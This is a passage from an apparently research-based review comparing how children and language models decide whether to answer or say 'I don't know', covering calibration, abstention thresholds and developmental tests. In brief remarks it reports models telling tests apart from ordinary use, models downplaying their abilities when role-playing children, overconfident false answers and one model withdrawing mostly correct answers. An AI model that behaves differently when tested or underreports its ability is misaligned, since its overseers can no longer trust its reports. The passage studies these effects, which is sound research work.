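RLCR trains monitoring and leaves control to whoever uses the answers. The model doesn't abstain, and Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will give false answers if it always answers. But a program could replace every answer below a chosen confidence with "I don't know". The right cutoff is the break-even confidence, which can be changed without retraining the model. This avoids the collapse that a harsh penalty can cause, because the penalty isn't used in training.

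The cutoff works only if the stated confidence is reliable. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* warns that overconfidence can be worse than an ordinary mistake. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right only half the time, its users have no reason to check the answer elsewhere.

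## How far does the comparison between children and models hold?

The children in the first prize game and the models in TruthRL faced the same payoffs. Pan and colleagues note that these payoffs set the break-even confidence at 50%. Whether we can learn anything about models from the children's results depends on what else the two have in common.

### A shared cause or a shared choice

Children and models guess for reasons that overlap only a little, so what helps children may not help models. Young children and Claude 3.5 Haiku both seem to mistake familiarity for knowledge, and schoolchildren and RL-trained models both practise almost entirely on problems that have solutions. But from the age of about six, children often guess because they think the adult expects an answer, and a model can guess without that pressure. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* tested small English,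 Japanese and classical Chinese models that had only learned to continue text, so no grader had rewarded their guesses. None expressed more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. The classical Chinese model expressed less (3.5% compared with 8.3%), perhaps because its training text used phrases like "this foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy.

A better basis for the comparison is the choice both face about whether to answer. A child and a model each have a candidate answer, some indication of how likely it is to be right, a criterion for giving it, and payoffs for answering or abstaining. This description applies wherever the answer came from and whether or not the respondent wants to please anybody. It supports weaker conclusions than a shared cause would. Researchers can use it to decide what to measure and anticipate what can go wrong, but not to predict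 which remedy will work.

Kumaran and colleagues used this description to estimate GPT-4o's criterion separately from its monitoring. When they told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry, it abstained about half the time when its confidence was about 77%. When they stated a threshold, the model was more cautious than they had asked. With a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time even when it was 80% confident in an answer.

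### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted Koriat and Goldsmith's method for 20 models. Each model had to answer a question and then choose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. It is zero for a model that withdraws answers at random and 100 points for one that withdraws all its wrong answers and no others.

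The same measure can be roughly calculated from the published averages for the first prize game and for GPT-4o's answers when it could abstain, assuming that the skipped questions would otherwise have received the same answers as under forced report.

| Respondent | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged about 7–12 | 53% | 9% | 44 points |
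| GPT-4o | 63% | 53% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of Cacioli's models | – | – | 39 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | −1 point |

The children chose at least as well as any of the models, but they answered different questions and played for prizes. The models' results also varied a lot between tasks. Claude's difference was 8 points on one kind of task and 93 on another. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all its answers were right on four of the five sets of tasks.

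In another of Cacioli's tasks, models could answer for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as a failure to regulate its answers, but the scoring rules suggest otherwise, because a model that is more than 50% sure earns more credit by answering directly than by taking a hint. Claude earned 91% of the available credit.

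### Do models respond to the payoffs?

Children skipped about 50% more questions when one mistake could make them lose everything. But models often don't respond to a stated rule at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with the kind of threshold instruction that Kalai and colleagues propose. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

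Poor monitoring doesn't explain this. In a separate test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give that answer. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

Results for more capable models are mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points, and they hardly ever abstained. Yet GPT-4o abstained more as its threshold rose. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did too, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by never answering.

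The prize game is therefore a better guide to rewards in training than to rules in a prompt. TruthRL's models didn't have to understand the reward for it to change their behaviour. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that even in training, a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right.

### One conversation or all of them

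An interviewer's instruction to a child applies to one conversation, but training changes how a model replies to everyone afterwards. The experiments on ground rules are therefore closer to experiments with prompts, and they provide little evidence about how long the effects of training last or how far they spread. Abstaining too often also has wider effects in a model, because the model withholds answers from all its users, than in a child who withholds evidence in one interview by saying "I don't know" too often.

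The prize game also doesn't predict the collapse that Bottman and Oblomkov found under a harsh penalty, because a child's decision about one question doesn't change how she answers all the others. An RL update can change a model's answers in this way.

Schooling may be the closest childhood equivalent to a model's training, since pupils who have solved hundreds of ordinary word problems will calculate the captain's age even when the problem gives no information about it. But Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, warn that feedback from human raters may simply remove a model's mistaken responses, and that children don't respond to reinforcement this way.

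Training can also have narrower effects than intended. Moon trained a model to follow stated thresholds, but the model stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one additional line.

### What the asker knows

Children admit ignorance more readily to an interviewer who missed the event. No published experiment seems to have tested this in models by asking the same unanswerable question twice, once as somebody who appears to know the answer and once as somebody who doesn't, so the available evidence is indirect.

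A model has to work out what the asker knows before it can adjust to it. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice versions of psychological tests about other people's minds. One test asks whether someone knows something, given what they have seen. Most children can judge this at an early age, but GPT-5.1 got only 62% right. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

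Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, found that models can be better at tracking another person's knowledge than their own. In a text-based game, players saw objects go into containers while people entered and left the room. A player who had been outside might have missed a change and could ask a teammate, but asking carried a penalty. Models that couldn't reason in writing did no better than chance at deciding when to ask. When six of them answered simple questions about who knew what, they were right 95% of the time about the teammate and 61.5% about themselves. With written reasoning, some recent models matched the human players.

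Ackerman compares this weakness with experiments by Rohwer and colleagues, in which children under six claimed to know which toy was in the box. It also resembles Pillow's finding that five-year-olds judge other people's certainty better than their own. But the models had to work out whether a character called "you" in a story might have missed something, which is different from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge.

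Suggestive questions made children abstain much less, but pressure from the asker can make a language model abstain more. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user insisted on a claim that the search results didn't settle. Abstention rose by 41 percentage points in one model and 21 in another, and hardly changed in two others. However, the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it couldn't do so counted as abstaining, so the request may explain the rise just as well as the pressure.

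Models do respond to other things about the asker. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that openings such as a plea for help with a big school project led models to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models given instructions from two speakers detected that one was easier to follow, but didn't reliably use this to decide when to ask for clarification.

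A child may also guess because a question feels like a test. Models can distinguish tests from ordinary use to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. Nobody has shown that recognizing a test makes models guess more.

The advice to tell a child that the interviewer wasn't there is among the least safe to apply to language models. A model may reply more carefully if a user tells it "I don't know the answer myself", but the child studies are weak evidence that it will.

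### What the respondent lacks

In most of these studies, the children lacked a detail about a single event or story. A model can lack several kinds of things, and the studies cover some of them better than others.

| What is missing | Example for a model | Nearest experiment with children |
|---|---|---|
| Information the question needs | A dose for a dog of unknown weight | The captain's age, or a story that leaves out a detail |
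| A fact it never learned or only half learned | Adam Kalai's birthday | The picnic pictures, a year later |
| A solution it might find with more work | A hard maths problem | None |

The comparison is closest when the question itself leaves out information, because both a child and a model can check the wording. It is looser when the respondent lacks a fact. A child knows which event the interviewer is asking about and can sometimes say that a detail wasn't there. A model answers from everything it retained from its training text and can't look back through that text to see whether it included, for example, a person's birthday.

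The child studies are least useful for hard problems. A child who never noticed the colour of the mother's dress can't work it out by thinking longer. A model can reason for longer, and RL can make it better at maths, so its chance of being right, which determines whether it should answer, may change during training. Results from children can't show how to set a penalty in that case.

A single abstention rate can hide these differences. Kirichenko and colleagues used a model to judge replies and told it to expect abstention both when nobody knows the answer and when the model being tested doesn't know it. *PassiveQA* (2026) instead distinguishes a topic that is missing altogether from a topic with a missing detail, and tells the user which it is. Scoboria and colleagues similarly preferred the answer "they didn't say" from witnesses who knew enough to give it.

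### Small samples and large effects of age

Some of the child studies are too small to support precise predictions even about other children. The experiment with useful and placebo rules, for instance, had only 40. Age also matters so much that there is no typical child to compare a model with. In the experiments with toys in boxes, even five-year-olds and six-year-olds behaved quite differently from each other.

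Models don't develop abilities in the same order as children, so we can't give a model a mental age and assume that whatever helps children of that age will help it. Tong and colleagues arranged six tests in the order children usually master them. An older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, mostly did better on the later tests, scoring 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%. GPT-5.1 did poorly on the early test about seeing and knowing but got 96% on a late one about hidden emotions. So although permission to say "I don't know" doesn't help preschoolers, that is no reason to think it won't help a particular model.

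The model studies also have a sampling problem. Asking one model a thousand questions, like asking one child a thousand questions, gives a precise picture of that individual but shows little about others. Moon's 12 versions come from only four related training recipes, and several RL experiments trained each model only once.

### Children's tests given to models

Researchers have given models many experiments from child psychology, but apparently none that compares models with children on unanswerable questions. Kosoy and colleagues converted 12 classic experiments into text and ran each ten times on LaMDA, a Google model. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant as proficient as a child, LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding but only 1.34 on working out causes. The researchers changed names and invented words because LaMDA had begun citing the original papers. Anyone testing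 a model on the unanswerable questions put to children, such as the one about angry jumpers, would need to take the same precaution.

The closest test of false knowledge is a questionnaire for adults that includes made-up terms such as "choraline", which some people claim to recognise. According to *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), a GPT model scored perfectly twice, and the researchers dropped the measure. This result doesn't show that the model would admit ignorance about a detail missing from a story.

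The closest comparison for interviews is *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which questioned a simulated witness about 300 legal cases. The witness hedged more on open questions than on closed or leading ones, as children do. But the simulator classifies each question by type before the witness replies, so its design may have produced the difference. In other studies, the model asks the questions. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* had ChatGPT question 40 children about a video, and *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 interview simulated children.

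Even a close match between a model and children can mislead. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) told two GPT models to play 1,296 children aged one to six, and the models' answers improved with the age of the character. A childlike mistake may therefore be role-play. How closely a model matches children can also depend on which children researchers choose. In *Private speech*, Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026) compared GPT-4o's self-talk while building with blocks to the results of two human studies. The correlation was 0.01 with one study and 0.93 with the other.

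Asking a model whether it really knows an answer may not work as it does with children. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named a type of coal but, when asked whether it knew the answer, replied that it didn't.

### Arguments over the comparison

Kosoy and colleagues argue that conversation alone can't establish what a child understands, and that the control conditions psychologists developed for this reason are just as useful with models. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adds that developmental tasks often separate poor reasoning from a misunderstanding of what the experimenter wants. Waterman and colleagues' comparison of nonsensical open questions with nonsensical yes/no questions is a good example of such a task.

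Tests designed for people may measure something else in a model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that the person would expect chocolate, but often said the same when the bag was transparent. Such tests need better controls, like the transparent bag. A researcher who asks a model an unanswerable question could likewise add the missing detail to the story and check that the model then answers.

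A deeper objection is that models and children learn too differently to compare. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe models as efficient imitation engines that pass on human culture, and suggest that they may need more than large amounts of language and images to do what a child can. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that models train on vastly more language than any child hears. These differences are good grounds for doubting that children and models guess for the same reason. They matter less when comparing how each decides whether to answer, because that comparison doesn't assume that their answers arise in the same way. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, similarly say that people and models can look quite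 alike in how they judge their own knowledge, but that many differences remain.

Critics can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing human mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks an ability. In the experiment with two short stories, adults guessed too often at unanswerable yes/no questions, so a model that guessed as often would be making a mistake that people make too.
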